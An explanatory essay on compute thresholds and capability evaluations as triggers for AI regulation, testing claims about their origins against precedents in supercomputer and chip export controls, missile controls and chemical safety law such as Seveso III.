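# Compute thresholds and capability tests as triggers for AI regulation, and where each came from

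## What a regulatory trigger is, and the claim about its origins

A regulatory trigger is a fact that, once established, makes a rule or duty apply. For example, a warehouse that holds more than a set tonnage of a toxic gas may need a safety plan, and a machine tool that cuts more finely than a set tolerance may need an export licence. AI laws need triggers too, because many of them aim to regulate only a small number of very capable models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that nobody can enforce or comply with such a law without some way to determine whether a given model belongs to the regulated category.

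Lawmakers can base a trigger on what went into a model, above all the computation used to train it, or on tests of what the finished model can do. One view is that officials with a background in export control and industrial safety would have written only rules based on inputs, and that capability tests were the distinctive contribution of the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders, policy institutes and company staff who organised around catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Whether this is right depends partly on what counts as a test.

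### Measures, scope and duties

An input metric measures the resources used to make something or the quantity of it held, such as the dollars spent on a training run, the arithmetic operations it uses, or the tonnes of chlorine in a tank. A performance parameter is a specified technical property of an item, such as a missile's range or the number of operations a chip performs per second. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified task, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a rule imposes further safeguards or duties.

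Triggers can also be divided into scope triggers, which determine whether a law applies to a model or developer at all, and duty triggers, which determine what someone already covered by the law must do next. The AI company Anthropic built its safety policy around duty triggers in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes that policy as a set of "if-then" commitments: if a model exceeded a certain level of capability, for example in biology that could help someone create a dangerous weapon, then stricter safeguards were required.

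A law can use both in a two-stage trigger, where an easily measured quantity brings a developer under review and an assessment then decides the duties. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend this design for AI, with compute as the "initial filter" and capability evaluations to determine which safeguards a model needs. They argue that a crude metric should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator, while more burdensome safeguards should depend on a more precise metric. They find the same structure in the EU's law on online platforms, under which platforms with 45 million monthly users must assess systemic risks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give compute and capability evaluations much the same roles, and Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds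 for AI Governance*, describe the compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

Either measure can do either job, though. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues for a mechanism to pause AI development, would use a compute threshold to stop training altogether, which is about as heavy a duty as a regulator can impose. It would use capability evaluations only to recalibrate that threshold.

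Compute nevertheless has practical advantages as a scope trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says it is by far the most common metric for thresholds in existing AI policy because fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before the model exists, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. A capability evaluation requires a trained model, so it cannot govern the decision to begin training. It is also easier to game than a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler note that a developer might adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing the model much, whereas cutting compute will generally produce a worse model.

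### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. An Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, and Heim and Koessler calculate that running one for a week comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The chip's speed is a performance parameter, while the week's total is an input metric.

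For a large language model of the standard design, a short formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numerical values) and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text the model processes, counted each time it processes them). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The approximation suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

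Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in the American executive order of October 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about as many parameters as the model in this example, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists it among the models estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more.

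The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* give the same formula and a second method based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second, half of it achieved), training the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 20 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running for seven and a half weeks. An outsider who knows the size of the data centre can therefore check the figure a developer calculated from the model's design.

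Someone still has to decide which operations to count. The Commission includes those used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples that were discarded, but lets developers exclude the compute used to train a larger "parent" model when they distil its abilities into a smaller one. It accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and longest phase, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total when they wrote. That advice is now dated, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that recent events have undermined the assumption behind nearly every major AI regulation that ever larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capability.

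### How each trigger sorts two models

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above writes fluently in a hundred languages but fails every test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Suppose also that a second developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, mostly code and security reports. Training it takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, 1/300 as much as the first model, and it passes the same tests easily.

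| Trigger | Large model, weak at the dangerous task | Small model, strong at the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered |
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |
| Speed of the chips used for training | Depends on the chips | Depends on the chips |
| Test of finding and exploiting software flaws | Not covered | Covered |
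| Compute above 10^25 FLOP, then the test | Reviewed, then few further duties | Never reviewed |

The last row matters most for the design of laws. A second-stage test can release a harmless model that the compute filter caught, but it cannot recover a dangerous model that the filter missed. A small but dangerous model is plausible. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that researchers who repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for toxic compounds had tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took very little compute compared with a leading language model.

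General-purpose models will follow the same trend. The article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a 300-fold gap closes in a little over six years.

Tests can also miss dangers. An evaluation of hacking skill doesn't show whether the large model can help with a pathogen, and nobody can write a test for a danger nobody has thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favors compute for this reason. The two invented models are also extreme cases. Among general-purpose models that developers build at about the same time with similar methods, the one with more compute will usually be more capable, so the two kinds of trigger will mostly cover the same models.

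### The claim in two parts

The view about origins contains two separate claims:

(A) Regulators drawing on export control and industrial safety would have produced only input thresholds.

(B) Evaluation-based triggers came from the AI safety community.

Claim A is about something that did not happen, while claim B is ordinary history, and either could be true without the other. Chemicals law might contain many tests of what a substance does, which would make A false, but the first people to propose such tests for AI models might still all have belonged to the safety community. Or the older traditions might have relied only on counting, while the tests for AI models came from another group, such as software security teams, which would make A true and B false.

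Claim A also needs a charitable reading, which is that regulators in these traditions would have kept to quantities an official can count or read off a specification sheet, and would not have asked whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. If "input thresholds" means input metrics in the strict sense, the claim is false, because export controls rely heavily on performance parameters. American controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, for example, used millions of theoretical operations per second.

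*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) credits papers by Anderljung, Shevlane, Heim, Koessler and others with the idea of tying regulatory scrutiny to training compute. Most of these writers clearly belong to the safety community, so not every compute threshold comes from the older traditions.

### Who belongs to the community

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues describe an "AI safety epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They trace its ideas to effective altruism (a movement concerned with doing the most good), longtermism and the study of existential risk. They find the community active in web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* also describes researchers who built their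 own intellectual ecosystem outside academia.

The AI safety community has a recognisable core but no clear boundary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say in *What Is AI Safety?* that there is no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. They favour a broad definition covering any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, but observe that people in the field often reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The choice of definition matters outside universities because it affects which researchers policymakers treat as experts.

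Claim B is almost trivially true under the broad definition, because anyone who devises a test for harmful behaviour in a model is doing AI safety. It could be refuted under the narrower definition, which centres on catastrophic risk. Some people are still hard to classify, such as a biosecurity specialist at a government laboratory who writes questions to probe a model's knowledge of pathogens, or a company engineer who attacks the firm's own product for commercial reasons. The narrower definition also includes the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim and Koessler worked when they wrote on compute thresholds. The community itself therefore wrote much of the literature that explains and defends triggers.

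### What could count as evidence

No document records what officials would have written without the safety community, so the evidence has to be indirect. The cleanest evidence comes from regulatory regimes older than the community, because nobody in it can have influenced them. These regimes show what a policy tradition, meaning a body of regulatory practice with its own habits, precedents and trained officials, could produce unaided. Even a brief look suggests that regulators used triggers other than tonnage. The American Toxic Substances Control Act, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, singles out "new" chemicals, which are those missing from a list that the environmental regulator keeps. But a precedent shows only that a tool was available, and officials might still not have used it for AI.

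Successive drafts of a bill can show exactly when a trigger was added or removed, though they seldom show who asked for the change. The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models above a compute threshold, as well as any model likely to perform as well as one above that threshold would have in 2024. Legislators later removed the performance clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill.

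That requires documented authorship. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky recalls working in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that develops tests of dangerous capabilities, to "develop and pitch" the idea of responsible scaling policies. In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky added that the plan had always been for such commitments to work through government policy. In a talk titled *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy lead described the team's task as figuring out what dangerous-capability evaluations should be used for, and gave triggering security requirements as one common answer. The order of events also fits B. In mid-2024, Koessler and colleagues reported that three leading companies had adopted capability thresholds and that regulators had not yet used them, although some seemed to be considering it. These are participants'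 accounts of company policies, and they don't show whether a legislature then copied the idea.

The remaining evidence comes from regulators who had less contact with the community, such as export-control offices, security agencies and the Chinese authorities that supervise online content. If regulators like these arrived at capability tests independently, both claims would be weaker.

The main difficulty is that an official who never met anyone in the community could still have picked up the idea from a company's safety policy or an earlier statute. By 2025 and 2026, when many of these officials wrote their rules, the community's work had been public for years, and Ahmed and colleagues stress that its members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank outside the community, has urged Congress to have a capability-based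 definition of frontier models developed. But it cites the EU AI Act as a law that already contains the idea, so the proposal is poor evidence that outsiders would have reached the idea on their own.

Rules that use only input metrics are just as hard to interpret. Their drafters may have followed export-control practice, borrowed the compute threshold from safety researchers, or concluded that capability tests were not ready. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending are more common in regulation, and the experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) saw the limits of current evaluations as an obstacle to setting capability thresholds. The type of trigger is therefore weaker evidence of a late rule's origins than which older statute the drafters cited, what hazard they had in mind and whose test they adopted.

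In the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on an effective altruism forum, one sceptic asked whether the safety movement had made a difference to research on the inner workings of models, given that companies had a market incentive to do it themselves. The same doubt applies to capability evaluations. Companies want to know what their products can do, and governments have their own reasons to find out whether a model can break into computer networks. Claim B is therefore easier to defend as a claim about who developed these evaluations first, and how much sooner, than as a claim that nobody else would have developed them.

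## Export controls on computers, missiles and chips

Export-control officials had to decide which computers were dangerous decades before anyone proposed controls on the weights of AI models. An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The hard cases are mostly dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, so officials need a way to tell a supercomputer from an office machine. US officials first named individual computers, then switched to calculating how fast a computer could run, and argued for years about whether speed was the right measure. The AI safety community had no part in the early rules on computers and missiles, so those rules are good evidence for testing claim A, that regulators from the export-control tradition would have produced only input thresholds.

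### From named machines to a formula

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. As Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) recount in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US government, the two countries worked for seven years from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. The Commerce Department applied the controls to new computers faster than 100 million floating-point operations per second. It didn't publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see its decisions as arbitrary. When Congress required a public definition, the department proposed 160 million operations per second in 1988, the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1 supercomputer.

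In 1990 CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance. It combines the speed of a computer's processing elements with the length of the numbers they handle to give a score in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. An official could calculate the score from the hardware specifications without running the computer.

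CoCom's members had considered using benchmarks, which time a computer as it runs a standard program. According to Goodman and colleagues, the members did not want hardware controls to depend on a result that also reflects the quality of the software. The same machine could score higher with a better compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The members wanted a number that was easy to derive, worked for many kinds of computer and did not depend on any particular use.

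The United States and Japan replaced their list with a limit of 195 Mtops in 1991. The main American limits then moved as follows.

| Year | Limit | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 Mtops | Definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | The same definition |
| 1996 | 2,000 Mtops (military buyers), 7,000 Mtops (civilian buyers) | Exports to countries such as China and Russia |
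| October 2000 | 28,000 Mtops | Exports to the same countries |
| 2001 | 85,000 Mtops | Exports to the same countries |
| 2002 | 190,000 Mtops | Exports to the same countries |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) | Exports to the same countries |

In *Export Controls* (2002), the GAO, Congress's auditor, counted seven revisions of the threshold since 1993, which had raised it nearly a thousandfold. Ordinary computers were improving so quickly that a fixed threshold soon covered machines nobody thought dangerous. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops by 2004. Under the 1996 rules, exporting many of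 them to a civilian buyer in China would have required a licence.

### How the Stanford study derived a threshold

Until 1995 nobody had publicly explained why the limit should be one number and not another. Goodman and colleagues then tried to derive it by asking which military applications need that much computing and which machines a government can still control.

They looked at the market to judge which computers could be controlled. A government cannot track a computer that is small and cheap, sells in large numbers through resellers, and lets its owner add processors without the maker's help. The study assumed that a popular model passes out of control about two years after its launch. By that measure, the most powerful uncontrollable machines scored 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995, and the study projected about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. A limit below that level would burden manufacturers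 without keeping the machines from anyone.

For the military applications, they asked the people who did the work to name the least powerful computer that could do it, and then looked up that computer's Mtops score. The minimum often depended on how soon the answer was needed, which may be within 24 hours for code-breaking and within seconds for missile defence. It could also be low. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a report that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray computer of 958 Mtops. Controls on computers faster than the minimum could not stop another country from doing the same calculations.

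If L is the score of the most powerful uncontrollable machine and A is the requirement of the least demanding important application above it, a sensible threshold T satisfies:

L ≤ T < A

In 1995 L was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. Clusters of research and development applications began at about 7,000 Mtops, and clusters of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore release very few of these applications. Raising it to 10,000 would release the computing needed for some advanced sonar and radar work, and raising it to 15,000 would also release military weather forecasting and some simulations of nuclear blasts. Once L exceeds what every application on the list needs, no threshold satisfies the condition and the control has lost its purpose. The study found that this had already happened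 for basic nuclear weapons design and most code-breaking, the two uses that had traditionally justified the controls.

When they chose the threshold, the officials who commissioned this work asked what a buyer could do with the machine, but they did not ask this about each computer that came up for export.

The Clinton administration relied on the study for its 1996 rules, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study had no empirical evidence for its judgement of which computers could not be controlled, and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. Officials could not explain why they had set the threshold for military buyers in China and Russia at 2,000 Mtops, well below the level classed as controllable in the study.

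In November 1997 Congress passed a law that required the president to justify each increase in the threshold by reporting on foreign availability, all potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. The report for the 2002 increase dealt mainly with availability. It predicted that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which would score close to 190,000 Mtops. GAO contacted the companies and found only one that made them. It also found that the report had little analysis of what a foreign military could do with the newly released computers. The threshold mostly followed the computer market, although it was supposed to depend on dangerous applications.

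### The search for a better measure

A more basic weakness of Mtops was that two computers with the same score could perform very differently on the same job. One might have too little memory to run the program. Another might consist of many processors with slow connections between them, which is fine for work that divides into independent pieces but useless when the pieces must constantly exchange results. Buyers could also link ordinary computers into a cluster whose combined power exceeded the limit.

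Goodman and colleagues suggested replacing the single score with a "trigger" based on an application profile. Officials would list the military applications that still needed computers whose export could be controlled, and record the speed, memory, connections, physical size and reliability each one required. A computer would need a licence if its profile came close to one on the list. Weakness in one respect could offset strength in another, so a very fast machine with poor connections might not need a licence. The proposed trigger was based on capability, although officials could have applied much of it from a specification sheet.

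In 1999 a House committee under Christopher Cox, which was investigating technology transfers to China, recommended a law requiring tests of computers proposed for export if buyers might combine them into clusters. McLoughlin and Fergusson list this among the committee's four recommendations on computers. The measure officials adopted in 2006 did not involve testing the exported machine.

That measure was adjusted peak performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American law after the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, agreed on it. The formula counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind that scientific simulation uses. It multiplies each processor's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by a weight and adds the results. The weight is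 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other kind.

With a limit of 0.75, an ordinary machine can reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needs a licence:

2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75

A vector machine reaches the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, a third of the speed at which a non-vector machine does. The bureau wanted this difference because, under Mtops, cheap, widely sold systems had scored the same as specialised ones that mattered much more for national security.

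The weights came partly from tests. The bureau chose 0.9 after analyzing applications and results on Linpack, a standard benchmark. It described 0.3 as a rough approximation of how the two kinds of machine compared over a representative range of applications. Officials used benchmarks to design the formula and to help choose the limit, but exporters only had to apply the formula. Officials had also considered counting processors, or adding memory and connection speed to the formula, but the bureau objected that all the alternatives raised problems of definition or required manufacturers to hand over more proprietary data.

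### Missiles: 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres

Missile controls come much closer to specifying a dangerous capability. Seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. The 500 kg figure is usually explained as the rough weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Member governments are to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports in this category, according to *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, a handbook to the rules. They have more discretion over systems with the range but not the payload (MTCR, 2017).

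The rule applies to any system that can perform the task it describes, whatever the seller intends, so it covers space launch vehicles that meet the two figures. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines "capable of" as suitable for a purpose, whether or not anyone configured the item for that purpose.

Officials can apply the rule without a test flight. Under the annex, they use the maximum range that the design allows, assuming full tanks, no wind and the trajectory that carries the rocket farthest. For a drone, they assume a one-way flight at the most fuel-efficient speed and height. They disregard operational restrictions, so a seller cannot escape the category by programming a long-range missile to stop at 250 km. They must also consider the trade-off between range and payload. A rocket advertised as carrying 300 kg over 400 km might be able to carry 500 kg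 over 300 km, and would then belong in the strictest category.

Officials apply this capability threshold by calculation, which works because engineers understand rockets well enough to derive range from mass, fuel and thrust. Calculation also deals with items that could do more than their sellers have shown, a problem that also arises in testing AI models.

### Controls that depend on the buyer

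Export law also has triggers based on who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do. Under the 1996 rules, a 5,000-Mtops computer could go to a civilian university in China without a licence, but needed one if the customer was a military laboratory. The United States dropped the separate limits for military buyers of computers in 2000, but used the idea again in 2003, when it freed most exports of general-purpose microprocessors from licensing but required licences for military uses and users in countries such as China and Russia.

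These triggers depend on what the exporter knows. GAO pointed out in 1998 that a company might be unable to tell a civilian customer in China from a military one without information that only the government had. Seventeen computers had already gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Inspections after delivery did not solve the problem, because an inspector could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating, and China had not always allowed inspections.

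Congress had already responded with a two-stage trigger in its law of November 1997. An exporter who wanted to sell a computer above 2,000 Mtops to one of the sensitive countries had to notify the Commerce Department, and the government had ten days to object. If an agency objected, the sale needed a licence. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* reports that from November 1997 to August 1999 the government approved 4,092 computers under the definition then in force. Only 141 of them had required a licence, which was a sign of a possible link to the military or to weapons proliferation. Export-control officials were therefore familiar with the design that Heim and Koessler later recommended for AI, a crude number followed by a closer look, although the officials examined the customer rather than the product.

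### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

When the US government decided to restrict China's access to AI chips in 2022, adjusted peak performance was the wrong measure. It counts only 64-bit operations, whereas developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Officials had stopped counting operations on shorter numbers in 2006 because they thought including them exaggerated a computer's scientific value.

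The new measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The rule of October 2023 named it total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The score multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The A100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same for both. The limit was set at 4,800, just below the A100's score. A 1988 proposal had similarly taken its figure from the Cray-1.

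Under the original rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of chips constantly passing results to one another, so slow connections should make a chip less useful for the purpose. The A100's connections ran at exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but connections that ran at 400, and it later did much the same to the more powerful H100 to produce the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Stanford study had proposed letting weakness in one respect offset strength in another, but manufacturers will weaken a chip to avoid the controls if this makes little difference to customers.

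The October 2023 rule dropped the condition about connections. A chip now fell into the strictest category if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling many small, efficient chips in place of a few large ones, a problem similar to the earlier one with clusters. A lower category began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

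| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the second rule. Its TPP is 32 points below the lower category's main limit, but its fast connections and memory make it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of the risk that it would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. The 2022 rule already contained a similar end-use control, which required licences for many less powerful chips if the exporter knew they were going into a supercomputer in China. It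 defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet.

None of these limits caps the total computation used to train a model. About seven H20s match the peak speed of one H100, and a developer can also run slower chips for longer. The chip rules are weaker evidence about the older tradition than the rules on computers and missiles, because by 2022 people with ties to the AI safety community were working in and around the US government.

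### Claim A on this record

Claim A is false here if read strictly, because speed, range and payload are all performance parameters. The missile rule is a capability trigger that officials apply on paper. Computer and chip limits are less direct, because their numbers are a proxy for the jobs a buyer might do with the machine.

The charitable reading, that such officials would have kept to numbers they could read off a specification sheet, is more plausible. Computers are a closer precedent for AI models than missiles are because, as with a model, a computer's specifications don't reliably predict how well it will do a particular job. CoCom's members responded to that problem by choosing a crude formula over a benchmark, and the Wassenaar countries chose another formula in 2005. A "capable of" rule like the one for missiles would have required officials to test AI models, because nobody can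 calculate from a model's size and training data whether it will find flaws in a bank's software. If officials had instead treated AI models as they treated computers, they would probably have settled on training compute or something like it.

CoCom's members considered benchmark tests but rejected them, objecting that a benchmark measures the software along with the hardware. That objection does not apply well to AI. An AI model is itself software, so a test of what it can do would measure the thing regulators want to control.

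## Industrial safety law: quantities, hazard tests and site assessments

Chemical safety regulators use hazard tests as well as quantity thresholds. Much of their law applies once a site holds more than a set quantity of a substance, such as a number of tonnes of chlorine. Laboratory tests often determine that threshold, and a company that exceeds it often has to study its own dangers in detail. The thresholds fit claim A, that officials trained in industrial safety would have written only input thresholds for AI, but the tests and studies count against it. The main rules date from between 1970 and 2012, and the AI safety community had no part in them.

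### Tonnes and tiers under Seveso III

In July 1976 a runaway reaction at a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. The European Community passed its first law on major industrial accidents in 1982. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), is usually called Seveso III. It puts sites into a lower or an upper tier according to the largest quantity of each dangerous substance likely to be there at any one time.

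The European Union sets thresholds for 48 named substances and for general categories such as flammable gases. A site enters the lower tier with 10 tonnes of chlorine or 50 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia, and the upper tier with 25 tonnes of chlorine or 200 tonnes of ammonia. The upper-tier thresholds range from one kilogram for dioxins to 50,000 tonnes for some flammable liquids.

An operator might hold slightly less than the threshold quantity of several substances, so the directive has a summation rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance (q) by its threshold (Q) and adds the results. The site is covered if:

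q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia. Neither reaches its lower-tier threshold, but together they bring the site into the lower tier:

6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

With the upper-tier thresholds, the sum is only 0.365 (6/25 + 25/200), so the site stays in the lower tier. If the operator expands to 20 tonnes of chlorine and 60 tonnes of ammonia, the site moves up, although neither substance reaches its upper-tier threshold alone:

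20/25 + 60/200 = 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1

The operator does this sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and a total of 1 or more in any of them is enough. Chlorine and ammonia are both toxic to inhale, so both count towards the health total.

Every operator covered by the directive must tell the authorities what is on the site and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator must also produce a safety report that identifies possible major accidents and demonstrates that the operator has taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit their consequences. Each upper-tier site needs emergency plans for the site and the area around it. Inspectors must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, unless the authority has set a different schedule based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

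Tonnage determines which operators must write a safety report, but some later duties depend on what the report contains. The authority can waive the emergency plan for the surrounding area based on the report. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, the authority must prohibit the use of all or part of the site. Operators must review the report at least every five years, after any major accident, and whenever new facts or technical knowledge justify it, including lessons from near misses.

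### The American process safety standard

The United States has had a similar rule to protect workers since 1992, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces it. OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* gives the thresholds in pounds, and they are much lower than the European ones.

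| Rule | Chlorine | Anhydrous ammonia |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso III, lower tier | 10 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Seveso III, upper tier | 25 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| US process safety management | 0.68 tonnes (1,500 lb) | 4.5 tonnes (10,000 lb) |

The American thresholds apply to a single process, meaning a vessel or a group of vessels that are connected or close enough to be involved in the same release. The Seveso III thresholds apply to the total quantity on the site. Two well-separated tanks with 600 kg of chlorine each would not be covered by the American standard, although the site holds more than the threshold. The American standard also has no equivalent of Seveso III's summation rule for different toxic chemicals.

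It has only one tier. Once a process is covered, the employer must carry out a process hazard analysis, in which a team identifies what could go wrong. The team must include someone with experience of that process. In one of the permitted methods, the hazard and operability study, the team considers, for each part of the plant, what would happen if, for example, the pressure were too high or the flow stopped. The employer must deal with the team's recommendations promptly and update the analysis at least every five years. Before changing the process, other than by replacing a part with one of the same specification, the employer must also consider how the change would affect safety.

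All of this applies only to listed chemicals. OSHA's list does not include ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, so the standard did not require a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, to analyse the hazards of storing it. In April 2013 a fire at the depot set off about 30 tons of the chemical, and the explosion killed 15 people. Similarly, a small but dangerous model can fall below a compute threshold.

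### The tests behind the tonnages

Someone has to establish how dangerous a substance is before a threshold in tonnes can be applied to it, so the threshold is not a pure input metric. Seveso III takes its hazard categories from the EU's general law on classifying chemicals. A substance in the most dangerous category for acute toxicity has a lower-tier threshold of 5 tonnes, while one in the next category usually has a threshold of 50 tonnes. For swallowed poisons, the boundary between the two categories is a lethal dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Toxicologists have traditionally estimated lethal doses from experiments on animals, so the result of an experiment can change the threshold tenfold.

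Explosives go through a longer sequence of tests, set out in a United Nations manual originally written for the transport of dangerous goods. A substance is first screened on paper, partly for groups of atoms that tend to make a molecule explosive, and needs testing only if it might be explosive. In one of the first tests, a technician packs the substance into a steel tube, sets off a charge at one end and checks whether the substance detonates along the tube. In another, the technician heats a sample in a steel tube with a small opening to see whether the tube bursts.

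Later tests establish whether a substance is too sensitive to transport and how the packaged product behaves. For instance, technicians set off one package in a stack or light a fire under the whole stack. The product belongs in Division 1.1 if practically everything explodes at once, and in Division 1.4 if the effects stay largely within the package. The lower-tier Seveso threshold is 10 tonnes for Division 1.1 and 50 tonnes for Division 1.4. A product can be in Division 1.4 partly because of its packaging, so an operator who unpacks it must apply the 10-tonne threshold unless there is evidence that the hazard still corresponds to Division 1.4.

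Whether Seveso III applies to a store of ammonium nitrate can depend on a test. Suppose a European depot holds 1,000 tonnes of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate and no other dangerous substance. If the fertiliser passes the EU's test of resistance to detonation, its lower-tier threshold is 1,250 tonnes, so Seveso III does not apply to the depot. If it fails, the lower-tier and upper-tier thresholds are 10 and 50 tonnes, so the depot holds 20 times the upper-tier quantity.

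The detonation test is a capability test in the ordinary sense. Testers try to make the material detonate, and the legal threshold depends on whether it does. An inspector who later checks how many tonnes are in the warehouse relies on that result.

### Screening chemical sites for terrorism risk

In October 2006 Congress authorised the Department of Homeland Security to regulate security at chemical sites that presented a high risk from terrorism. The department had to identify those sites. Its programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, is one of the clearest two-stage triggers outside AI.

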